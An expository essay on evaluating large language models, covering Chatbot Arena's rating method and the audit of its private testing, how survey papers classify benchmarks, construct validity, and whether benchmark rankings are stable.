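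### Turning votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena collects votes, each comparing two models on one visitor's question, so it has no table of scores to average. Some pairs of models are never compared, and a plain win rate would favour models that happened to be matched with weak opponents.

The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry method, published in 1952 and also common in sport and online games. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that, ties aside,

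P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If model A has a strength of 3 and model B a strength of 1, A should win 75% of their contests. If model C has a strength of 0.5, A should beat C about 86% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. A program finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable and converts them to a points scale. On that scale, a model that is 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

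The method corrects for weak opponents, but it can produce the same reversal as the mean win rate. Suppose each scenario in the earlier example is one vote between every pair of models. When all pairs meet equally often, Bradley–Terry ratings rank the models by total wins. With C and D included, B wins seven of its nine contests and A wins six, so B gets the higher rating even though A won two of the three contests between them. A single rating can't show that a model is better than its rival at some kinds of question and worse at others.

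The rating therefore depends on what visitors ask, which changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the site by researchers from Cohere, Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere, reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Visitors also favor some subjects over others. A released sample of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site has separate rankings for some languages, which are probably more useful to a Russian speaker than the overall one.

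These shifts cause more trouble when models leave the site. The audit simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Early votes came mostly from the first kind of task, and later votes mostly from the second. Removing D halfway through completely changed the final order of the models, because D's rating then reflected only the tasks on which it was weak.

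The audit found that 205 of 243 public models on the real site had almost stopped appearing, though the operators had listed only 47 as retired. If removals split the models into two groups with no contests between them, the votes contain no information about how the groups compare.

### Private tests and the Llama 4 case

The audit's most serious charge is that the site let some companies test several versions of a model under false names, publish the score of the one they chose, and keep the rest secret. Between January and March 2025 the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google, but none from academic labs.

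Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, just as choosing the best of several prompts does. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. A company that could publish only the higher score would gain several places by luck.

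A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. With margins like these, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true rating. Larger gains require real differences between the versions. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a bigger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. (The audit also simulated the gain, but its figures conflict. One passage gives about 100 points for ten versions and another about 50 points for 20.)

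The two kinds of gain call for different responses. A gain from luck should fade as the chosen model collects new votes, provided that the site leaves the old ones out of its rating. If a company instead releases the version that visitors actually prefer, the score is accurate, but the company may have tuned its model to the tastes of one website's visitors.

Companies can also learn from the questions visitors ask. By the audit's estimate, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model and compared them with a Llama model on 500 prompts taken from the Arena. The version trained without data from the site won 23.5% of its contests, and the version that got 70% of its training data from the site won 49.9%. The score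 on MMLU hardly changed, going from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the data improved the model's answers to Arena questions but not its general knowledge. GPT-4o judged the contests, so the effect on visitors' votes could be smaller or larger.

Several employees of Cohere, whose models compete on the site, helped write the audit, which discloses this. It recommends that the site publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena, which runs the site, replied that any developer may submit models for testing, and that a developer who chooses to submit more isn't treating the others unfairly. Equal access would address part of the complaint, but it wouldn't stop the published scores from being too high, because every developer could still pick its luckiest result.

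By then Meta had shown that a published rating could be misleading. When it announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score that put the model in second place. The score came from votes on an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released for download. LMArena tightened its rules and added the released version, which ranked far lower.

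## How surveys sort the evaluation literature

A leaderboard covers only the benchmarks its makers chose. Someone looking for other tests, such as ones for medical advice or Polish, usually starts with a survey paper, which collects other people's benchmarks, sorts them into categories and describes them in tables.

The strictest surveys list their search terms and their rules for including a paper, so that others can repeat the search. The broad surveys of language-model evaluation are looser. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tabulate 46 "popular" benchmarks, and Ni and colleagues cover 283 "representative" ones. Neither group explains in its introduction how it found the benchmarks or why it considers them popular or representative. Chang and colleagues add in a footnote that they have very likely missed some. An empty category may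 therefore mean either that nobody has built such a test or that the survey's authors missed it.

### Four ways to divide the field

Chang and colleagues organise the field by three questions: what to evaluate, where and how. "What" is the task, "where" is the choice of datasets and benchmarks, and "how" is mainly whether a program or a person does the marking. Keeping these apart is useful because two teams can give a model the same medical exam and mark it differently.

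But the survey has about 16 pages on "what" and three on "how". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *LLMEval*, complained that the field had this imbalance. They collected 243,337 judgements from 2,186 people to compare scoring methods.

Under "what", Chang and colleagues have seven headings, and these mix different kinds of thing. Medicine is a subject, robustness is a quality, and "agent applications" is a way of using a model. A test of whether medical advice is biased would fit under at least two of them. (The survey also lists what models can and can't do, but those verdicts describe the models of 2023. One of them, that models can't take part in mathematical research, is no longer true.)

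*Evaluating Large Language Models* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations by the concern behind them. The "knowledge and capability" group covers what a model can do. "Alignment" covers whether its output fits human values and expectations, and includes bias, toxicity and truthfulness. "Safety" covers robustness and the risks of very capable models. A separate part on specialised models covers medicine, law and other fields.

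The safety chapter ranges from typos in prompts to tests of whether a model could acquire resources and copy itself, which include listing the top BBC articles and carrying out targeted phishing. Grouping these together usefully draws attention to risks that evaluators might otherwise leave out. *OpenEval* (2024) describes a platform for testing Chinese models that arranges its 35 benchmarks by Guo and colleagues' three groups. It notes that the existing Chinese platforms had no tests for behaviour such as power-seeking.

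Ni and colleagues divide benchmarks by scope. "General capabilities" covers language, knowledge and reasoning, "domain-specific" covers fields from chemistry to finance, and "target-specific" covers risk, reliability, agents and anything that doesn't fit the other two groups. The general and domain-specific groups are hard to keep separate. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is in the domain-specific group under natural sciences, while GSM-Symbolic, a variation on it, is in the general group under reasoning. Mathador-LM, a maths game, is in both.

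In *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*, Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by allowing a benchmark to have several labels. They want a searchable register of European benchmarks, and adapted their categories from a 2023 catalogue by the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore. Their scheme covers language in much more detail than the others, with separate labels for dialects, speech, sarcasm and politeness, and switching between languages in mid-conversation. The register would also record whether each benchmark is original, machine-translated, human-translated or fully adapted to the local culture.

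### Three tests, four schemes

Particular tests make the differences easier to see. One row below covers TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to prompt a model to repeat common falsehoods. The other two rows cover types of test (medical exam questions and tasks in which an agent uses websites) because the surveys don't all discuss the same examples.

| | Chang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Ni and colleagues | Vintar and colleagues |
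|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Language tasks: factuality | Alignment: truthfulness | Target-specific: hallucination | Safety and trustworthiness: misinformation |
| Medical exam questions | Medical applications: examinations | Specialised models: medicine | No heading for medicine | Knowledge and reasoning: medicine |
| Web tasks for agents | Agent applications | Safety: risk | Target-specific: agents | Knowledge and reasoning: agency |

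The heading a survey puts a benchmark under affects how readers will explain a bad score. A model that fails TruthfulQA seems to need more knowledge if the benchmark tests factuality. If it tests alignment, the model may have learned the truth and still repeat the falsehood because people write it so often. Chang and colleagues put TruthfulQA under factuality, but they report that larger models weren't necessarily more truthful on it, which fits the alignment heading better.

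Chang and colleagues organize medical evaluations most helpfully. They group exams with patients' questions and assistance for doctors, so a reader can see that passing an exam is only one part of medical use. Ni and colleagues spread medical tests across several categories. PubMedQA, which asks questions about biomedical research, is under biology, a test of medical hallucinations is under risk, and a test of clinical decisions is under agents. A hospital using their survey could easily find one of these and miss the other two.

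In the agent row, Guo and colleagues put WebArena, which asks agents to complete ordinary tasks on working websites, under "safety: risk". They report that the best agent, based on GPT-4, succeeded 10.59% of the time. That is a poor score as a measure of capability but mildly reassuring as a measure of risk, since an agent that fails at most ordinary web tasks is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Both readings are reasonable, but a scheme with one place per benchmark gives the reader only one of them. Chang and colleagues' survey has a heading for agents, but the text under it mostly describes systems that use tools, with little on how to test them.

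Multiple labels would solve much of this. Vintar and colleagues already give LiveBench, a set of regularly updated questions, as an example of both mathematics and agency. But someone still has to apply the labels consistently. Their scheme also defines agency as long-term planning and consistent decisions, so a user looking for benchmarks on agents that might do harm wouldn't find them under that label alone.

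### Problems that the surveys report

Ni and colleagues and Vintar and colleagues both warn about contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. Vintar and colleagues note that publishing a benchmark's questions lets others check the results, but also means the questions can end up in training data. Chang and colleagues mention a cruder failure, in which researchers who had accidentally put the correct answers in the prompts announced that GPT-3.5 could solve exams from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

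All four surveys recommend tests that change over time, and the two from 2023 already noted the first attempts at them. Chang and colleagues describe projects that pay people to keep writing new, harder questions. Vintar and colleagues report that LiveBench gets new questions from recent sources every month.

Vintar and colleagues cite a study of cultural bias in MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, which found that 28% of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Translating MMLU into Slovene doesn't change those proportions. Writing a new test from local material avoids the problem. One Italian benchmark, for example, uses 10,000 questions from the country's public exams. But scores on such a test can't be compared directly with those in other languages.

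Law shows the limits of translation even more clearly. Ni and colleagues found many legal benchmarks for China, the United States and Korea, but each typically covers a single country's system, and translating a test of Korean law doesn't make it a test of another country's law. The science and mathematics benchmarks in their table are also narrow. By their own labels, 39 of the 43 are in one language, and none is in more than two.

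Ni and colleagues also complain that most benchmarks grade only the final answer, so a model can lose all the credit for a long maths problem through one arithmetic slip. The physics benchmark PhysicsArena instead grades three stages: identifying the variables, setting up the physical process and solving it. But grading a model's written reasoning can also mislead. Guo and colleagues describe a study in which models' explanations poorly predicted their answers to related questions, and plausible explanations were no better than the rest.

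Guo and colleagues set out to extend Chang and colleagues' survey, and Vintar and colleagues discuss all three of the other papers, so the agreement among the four should not count as four independent findings. The measurements, such as the MMLU figures, deserve more weight than the number of surveys that repeat a complaint.

### How far to trust the tables

Ni and colleagues' tables include each benchmark's language, format, scoring method and size. The sizes for MMLU (15,908), SWE-bench (2,294) and HumanEval (164) are correct, but other entries are badly wrong.

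They list HELM as multilingual, with 17,431,479 items. Liang and colleagues tested only English, and that number is the total of all the queries they sent to their 30 models. The average is about 581,000 queries per model, including repeated runs and altered versions of the same questions. HELM later added an Arabic leaderboard, but the label is still wrong because the figure comes from the original 2022 tests.

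The size column, it turns out, has no fixed unit.

| Benchmark | Size in Ni and colleagues' tables | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,908 | Questions |
| SORRY-Bench (unsafe requests) | 9,240 | 440 requests, each in 21 versions |
| In-the-wild jailbreak prompts | 107,250 | Probably combinations of prompts and questions; the text gives 1,405 prompts |
| HELM | 17,431,479 | Queries to all models |
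| GSM8K | 85,000 | Apparently a slip for about 8,500 problems |

MMLU is one of the tests in HELM, so sorting the benchmarks by size would compare a collection with one of its parts, and HELM would appear about 1,100 times as big.

The survey also describes some benchmarks inconsistently. It lists SuperGLUE with 20,483 items in one table and about 110,000 in another. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is listed with either 448 or 1,100. KoLA, a test of knowledge, is described as monolingual in one place and bilingual in another. SimpleSafetyTests is listed with 3,000 items in the table and 100 in the text.

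Surveys can also disagree about the same benchmark. Ni and colleagues describe LiveBench as a multilingual collection of private user queries with a language model as judge, while Vintar and colleagues describe it as an English benchmark with questions from recent sources and automatic scoring. This matters more than a wrong total, because Ni and colleagues recommend LiveBench as a model for avoiding contamination, and anyone copying it would need to know how it works. Ni and colleagues also label TruthfulQA multilingual, while Vintar and colleagues call it English and list its translation into 20 other languages as a separate dataset. Vintar and colleagues are more likely to be right.

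Other papers have similar inconsistencies. Chang and colleagues list C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams, as a general benchmark in their table but discuss it among the specific benchmarks in their text. They call TruthfulQA widely used but leave it out of the table. Vintar and colleagues attribute eight categories to Chang and colleagues but name only seven.

Some summaries of the surveys also contain mistakes. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) credits Chang and colleagues with the division into capability, alignment and safety, which is Guo and colleagues' best-known contribution. It describes Guo and colleagues' survey as being about the limitations of current practice and how to make results more reproducible.

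These checks cover only a few entries, mostly for well-known benchmarks, so they don't give an error rate for all 283. They do show that readers should check a survey table's numbers against the benchmark's own paper before using them.

### What a category can't tell the reader

Surveys usually classify a benchmark by what its makers say it measures, so even a table with no mistakes would not show whether it does. Ni and colleagues' tables have ten columns, and none of them records whether anyone has checked that the scores measure what is listed under "Focus".

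Category names can mislead. In their introduction, Ni and colleagues use "data leakage" to mean test questions ending up in training data, and cite the benchmark C²LEVA. Later they define a category called "Data Leak" as models giving away sensitive personal information, and include C²LEVA in it. They also include KoLA, which they had already listed as a test of knowledge. Someone who chose privacy benchmarks from this category could end up testing something other than privacy.

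One column of the table records how often other papers have cited each benchmark, but these counts are not a reliable sign of quality. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of social bias, have 1,238 and 821 citations, yet the HELM team rejected both as seriously flawed. Ni and colleagues criticise them instead for relying on handwritten examples and covering too little. A larger set of examples with the flaws the HELM team found would answer that criticism but still fail to measure bias.

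A survey is still a good way to find candidates, and it would have led the HELM team to both datasets. To reject them, the team had to know what researchers had found when they examined the questions. Bean and colleagues looked for evidence of that kind in their review of 445 benchmarks, checking how each benchmark's makers justify the claim that it measures what it is said to measure.

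## Whether a benchmark measures what it names

Since the 1950s, makers of psychological tests have also been expected to show that a test measures what it names. In the first half of the twentieth century, according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, psychologists judged a test by how well its scores predicted an outside measure, called the criterion. An air force could check its aptitude test by seeing which recruits later qualified as pilots. This method didn't work for traits such as anxiety, which have no such criterion.

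From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test, and settled on four types of validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores agree with a later criterion, and concurrent validity if they agree with one measured at about the same time. It has content validity if its questions fairly sample the material the test is meant to cover. The committee added construct validity for traits that no single criterion or body of material can define. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to establish it.

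"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" treated a trait as part of a theory. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores will rise before an operation, fall after successful treatment, and have little to do with vocabulary. Researchers can check each prediction, and if one fails, they have to work out whether the test or the theory is wrong. The paper called the full set of predicted links between traits and observations a nomological network.

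Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the exam company Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity* (1987) that construct validity is the only type of validity and needs several lines of evidence. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he divided it into six aspects, including the consequences of using the scores. If schools drop music lessons to prepare pupils for a maths test, Messick would count that when judging the use of the test.

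AI researchers are borrowing a standard of construct validity that psychologists often fail to meet. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that hardly anyone follows Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### GSM8K under six headings

Bean and colleagues' account of construct validity includes these six kinds of evidence.

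| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Does it look like a test of the construct? |
| Content | Do the items cover everything important in the construct? |
| Ecological | Does the task resemble real use? |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict later performance? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other tests of the same construct? |
| Discriminant | Do they agree less with tests of different constructs? |

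GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, has good face validity because sharing out batches of cookies obviously takes some reasoning. This is weak evidence, though, because it concerns only how the questions look, and a model may answer them by another method, such as remembering the solution.

A benchmark of grade-school maths problems covers arithmetic at that level well but reasoning in general very thinly, so its content validity depends on what it is meant to measure. Every problem has a number as its answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can weigh conflicting evidence or notice that a question has no answer. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with how much reading comprehension and how much logical reasoning it requires.

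GSM8K's problems also look a lot like homework, so it is a fairly realistic test of a homework helper. But it scores only the final number, and a pupil also needs an explanation. It is less realistic as a test of a model that helps an office worker, whose sums may involve figures that are missing or hard to find in a spreadsheet.

Researchers could test predictive validity by checking whether models with higher GSM8K scores later make better maths tutors. The drop in scores on newly written problems suggests that the percentage itself is a poor predictor of performance even on closely related work.

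There is better evidence on how GSM8K relates to other benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, including GSM8K and another maths test called MathQA. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of models and checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

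τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The two maths benchmarks converged only modestly, with a tau of 0.55. Ignoring ties, they agreed on which model was better in about 78% of pairs. Discriminant validity was worse, because the maths benchmarks agreed more on average with four tests of common sense (0.64) than with each other.

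BBQ is a test of social bias, but it may also measure reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A model that wrongly picks "John" when the correct answer is "unknown" may be prejudiced or just bad at reasoning.

### What benchmark makers do in practice

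Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers deal with such questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to cut these to 522, mainly by removing papers that didn't introduce a benchmark. Finally, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of these and answered a long list of questions about each.

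| Part of the benchmark | What the reviewers found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The paper defines it | 78.2% |
| | The definition is contested (of those given) | 47.8% |
| Task | Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| | Only artificial tasks | 28.5% |
| Items | At least some come from an existing benchmark | 42.6% |
| | All come from whatever data was readily available | 12.3% |
| Metric | Exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% |
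| | Exact matching only | 40.7% |
| Results | Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Claims | Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Exact matching is fine where a question has one short answer. A contested definition is also acceptable if the benchmark's makers say which one they chose, since "harmlessness" will always mean different things to different people. The 16.0% figure is harder to excuse, because a basic margin of error takes very little work to calculate.

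According to the counts in the review's appendix, only 23 papers, or about 5%, compared their results with a more realistic setting, for instance by checking whether a model that passes medical exams also helps doctors in practice. The review's figure of 31.2% is too high because it includes 119 benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic.

The reviewers judged the claims in 435 papers to be consistent with the paper's own definition of its construct, and inconsistent in only 18. If that's right, researchers seldom overstate their results in the paper that introduces the benchmark. Exaggeration may come later, when companies and journalists quote the score without the definition. But claims are also more easily consistent with a definition when it is vague.

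Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the construct precisely and state what it leaves out. If nobody agrees on a definition, it can help to say what the construct isn't. For instance, repeating memorised answers isn't reasoning.
2. Measure only the construct. If answers must follow a strict format, test separately whether models can produce the format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. An exam that bans calculators uses convenient numbers, so it won't show how a model copes with awkward ones.
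4. If the items come from an older dataset, explain its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some items secret.
6. Use statistics to compare models, and report the uncertainty.
7. Study the errors to see whether models fail at the construct or at something else.
8. Justify every step from the definition to the final claim.

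They don't expect every benchmark to do all this, but they suggest that makers publish a completed checklist with a reason for each item they skipped. This seems sensible, since a reader can then judge whether an omission matters for a particular use. GSM8K's makers, for example, would have had to state that they included no error analysis.

The review may have missed a fair number of benchmarks. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to screen papers and checked its choices against human decisions on 50 papers. People had selected nine of the 50, and the model found eight of those nine. With so small a sample, the true share it finds could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 98%. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and everything published since.

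The bigger problem is that the reviewers often disagreed. Two of them independently assessed each of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a formula that corrects for chance:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of papers on which the two reviewers gave the same answer, and k is the number of possible answers. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random answers give 0. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate.

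Reviewers agreed much less on some of the questions behind the headline figures. Two reviewers gave the same answer on whether a paper defined its construct 53.7% of the time, with a κ of only 0.073. If both had said "yes" at random 78% of the time, they would have agreed on about 66% of papers. The sample is small and the shortfall could be due to chance, but there is little sign that the reviewers shared a standard. They agreed on whether the task looked suitable for the construct in 95% of papers, and on how closely it resembled real use in 32%.

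The 78.2% and "under 10%" figures are therefore rough estimates, as is the 53.4%, where κ was 0.305. The review is still good evidence that many benchmarks have gaps, since even a generous reviewer would struggle to find validity evidence in most of the papers that lack it. It isn't precise enough to show whether practice is improving by a few percentage points a year.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

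A benchmark with serious gaps may still support a modest conclusion, so *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim someone wants to make. It quotes Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Their main example is a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Someone might conclude that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Both conclusions rest on the same score, but the second goes much further beyond what was tested.

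Evaluators using the framework determine whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is anything they can measure directly, such as accuracy on questions from a certain textbook. A construct, such as "mathematical reasoning", is something they can only measure through something else. They also need to check whether the benchmark measured exactly what the claim is about.

| Claim based on a high olympiad score | Evidence needed |
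|---|---|
| The system can solve olympiad problems | The test covers the full range of such problems, and the result holds for new ones and in other settings |
| It can solve textbook linear algebra problems | The above, and olympiad scores predict textbook scores |
| It has expert-level mathematical reasoning | The test covers the parts of reasoning, agrees with other measures of it, and can be told apart from measures of memory or verbal fluency |

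The middle claim doesn't require a definition of mathematical reasoning. If olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, a publisher can use the olympiad scores to choose a model to check its answer pages. Salaudeen and colleagues take this practical view from the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen, who objected that Messick's habit of putting everything under construct validity undervalued tests that are simply useful.

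Salaudeen and colleagues think the textbook claim may be reasonable because olympiad problems often use undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. That reason is doubtful, since the contest is designed so that ingenious pupils can solve the problems with school mathematics. Performance on the two kinds of problem may still be correlated, but an evaluator would have to test some models on both to find out, as the framework recommends.

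The paper also discusses GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which one AI developer presented as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning". GPQA scores are fairly good evidence of how well a model answers questions like these, because experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than other people. A claim about graduate-level science in general needs evidence from other subjects and from questions without answer options. A claim about reasoning that carries over to entirely new fields needs far more evidence than GPQA can provide.

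Such distinctions can have legal consequences. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have more obligations.

The framework makes it easier to see what evidence is missing, but it doesn't define how much is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues grade the GPQA claims as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and they describe these grades as subjective. Bean and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed about simpler questions, so two evaluators could easily reach different grades. Claims about constructs also need a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built one for AI.

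### The museum of everything

The broadest claim made for a benchmark is that it measures general ability. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can. The title refers to a *Sesame Street* picture book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

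Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Researchers treat high scores on a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general ability.
2. Every benchmark is a finite set of examples that particular people chose for particular reasons.
3. General ability has no fixed limits, so no finite set can contain it or stand for it.
4. A score therefore measures performance on the chosen examples, whatever the benchmark's name suggests.
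5. A rising score is therefore not progress towards general ability.

Raji and colleagues' main cases are GLUE and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. The first two steps describe both well. The G in GLUE stands for "General", but no theory of language implies that its nine tasks make up understanding. ImageNet's main competition had 1,000 categories, but more than a hundred were breeds of dog, so they did not represent the visible world evenly.

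Every test is finite, so if that alone ruled out broader conclusions, as the third step implies, nobody could learn anything from a sample. Yet a pollster can question 1,000 people and learn something about millions, and a learner who drives safely through one town will probably drive safely through the next.

A pollster can generalize from a sample because the population is known and there is a fair way to draw people from it. Tests of general ability have no such population, because nobody has a list of everything that people might ask of a language model. Nobody can therefore say whether GLUE's nine tasks or MMLU's 57 subjects are a fair sample. This argument is narrower than Raji and colleagues' museum comparison, but it is much harder to answer. Benchmark makers can still name a population they can describe, such as the questions that customers sent to a bank last year, and limit their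 claims to that. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for specific, well-described tasks, and they recommend using other methods, such as audits, alongside them.

A rising benchmark score can be evidence of wider progress even if the benchmark doesn't measure general ability, as long as the changes that raise the score also tend to improve performance elsewhere. Language models have become more general since 2021, and their scores on broad benchmarks have risen too. That doesn't by itself show that the scores are good evidence of wider progress, since larger models and more training data could have caused both. Researchers need to check whether models that do better on one test also do better on others.

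### The defence from stable rankings

Image recognition benchmarks usually measure what they name. Moritz Hardt builds a defence of benchmarks on this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that introduces his book of the same title. He accepts nearly all the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and that scores don't carry over to the real world. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks they worked because model rankings are far more stable than scores.

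Two tests can easily rank models in the same order without a model's score on one predicting its score on the other. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on one test, and 75%, 62% and 50% on a harder one. The order is unchanged, but the scores are 15 to 20 points lower.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes an attempt to recreate ImageNet's test images by following the original procedure. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, a worrying drop for anyone relying on the absolute scores. Their ranking changed much less. In one easier version of the new test, where scores fell by about a point, each of the top 13 models moved by at most one place.

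Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but designed to be as different from it as possible, using noisy material from the web. They trained each of the main model designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on the new data, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. According to Hardt, rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, also largely match those on ImageNet.

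*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies validity theory to ImageNet and similarly concludes that scores are poor evidence of the error rate to expect on other pictures, but much better evidence of which model is better. This is a strong reply to the fifth step of Raji and colleagues' argument, and it uses one of their own main examples. However, it supports only a claim of progress in recognising images, which is much narrower than progress towards general ability. *ImageNot* also compared designs, each trained from scratch on the same data, whereas people choosing a language model have to compare finished products.

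Hardt thinks the defence is weaker for language models because developers train them on different and often secret collections of text, so one model may have had much more practice at a certain kind of test. He compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. Language-model leaderboards also combine many tasks, and HELM showed that adding weak models to such a ranking can reorder the strongest. Models are also starting to outperform the people who would mark their work. Other models can act as judges, but when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

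Zhang and colleagues tested the cramming explanation. For the models as released, the average tau between benchmarks was 0.52. They then gave every model the same extra training on examples from each benchmark before testing it on that benchmark, which took 1,464 separately trained versions. The average tau rose to 0.76, so two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

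Agreement between GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The maths tests now agreed better with each other than with the tests of common sense (0.72 on average). Two valid maths tests should show this pattern, so unequal practice had probably hidden it before. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for the same two benchmarks using a method that needs no separate training examples.

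Several features of the study limit what can be concluded from the 0.76. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so, as with HELM's correlations, much of the agreement comes from big models beating small ones. Nearly all the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks where the extra training went wrong, for instance because it failed to improve more than a fifth of the models, and these might have agreed less well. None of this explains why agreement rose so much, since the models and benchmarks were the same before and after the extra training.

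A more practical limitation is that the new rankings show how good a model could become with training. This is useful to a company that plans to adapt an open model to its own work. But someone who opens a chatbot gets the model as released, so the less consistent ranking is the relevant one for them. Outsiders also can't retrain many of the leading commercial models freely enough to repeat the experiment.

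Stable rankings don't show that benchmarks measure what they are named for, either. Even after the extra training, the common-sense tests agreed slightly better with general question-answering tests (0.81) than with one another (0.76). If a model ranks about the same on tests of common sense, medicine and maths, the tests may all be measuring something they have in common. The rankings would then support the claim that one model is better than another, but would be little evidence of common sense in particular.

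For some decisions, ranking models isn't enough. A clinic needs to know how often a model gives dangerous advice, and a developer needs to know whether its model can help someone build a weapon. Even the safest of ten models may be too dangerous to use, which a ranking wouldn't show.

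## Inferring general abilities from tables of scores

Benchmarks on different subjects tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. One possible reason is that a few general abilities affect scores on many benchmarks, just as skill with numbers helps a pupil in both physics and bookkeeping. Researchers call such abilities latent because they can't observe them directly and must infer them from the pattern of scores.

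### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes how a latent ability produces right and wrong answers. Its two-parameter model gives the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. For example, two models with abilities of 0 and 1 might answer three items.

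| | Easy item (a = 1, b = −1) | Hard item (a = 1, b = 2) | Sharp item (a = 3, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with θ = 0 | 73% | 12% | 18% |
| Model with θ = 1 | 88% | 27% | 82% |

The sharp item separates the two models far better than the others do. Nobody knows any of these numbers in advance. As *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains, evaluators have to estimate them from the table of results, with AI systems as the test-takers. A program looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that fit the recorded answers best. (Land used the same theory to find faulty answer keys. If strong models fail an item that weak ones pass, the key is a natural suspect.)

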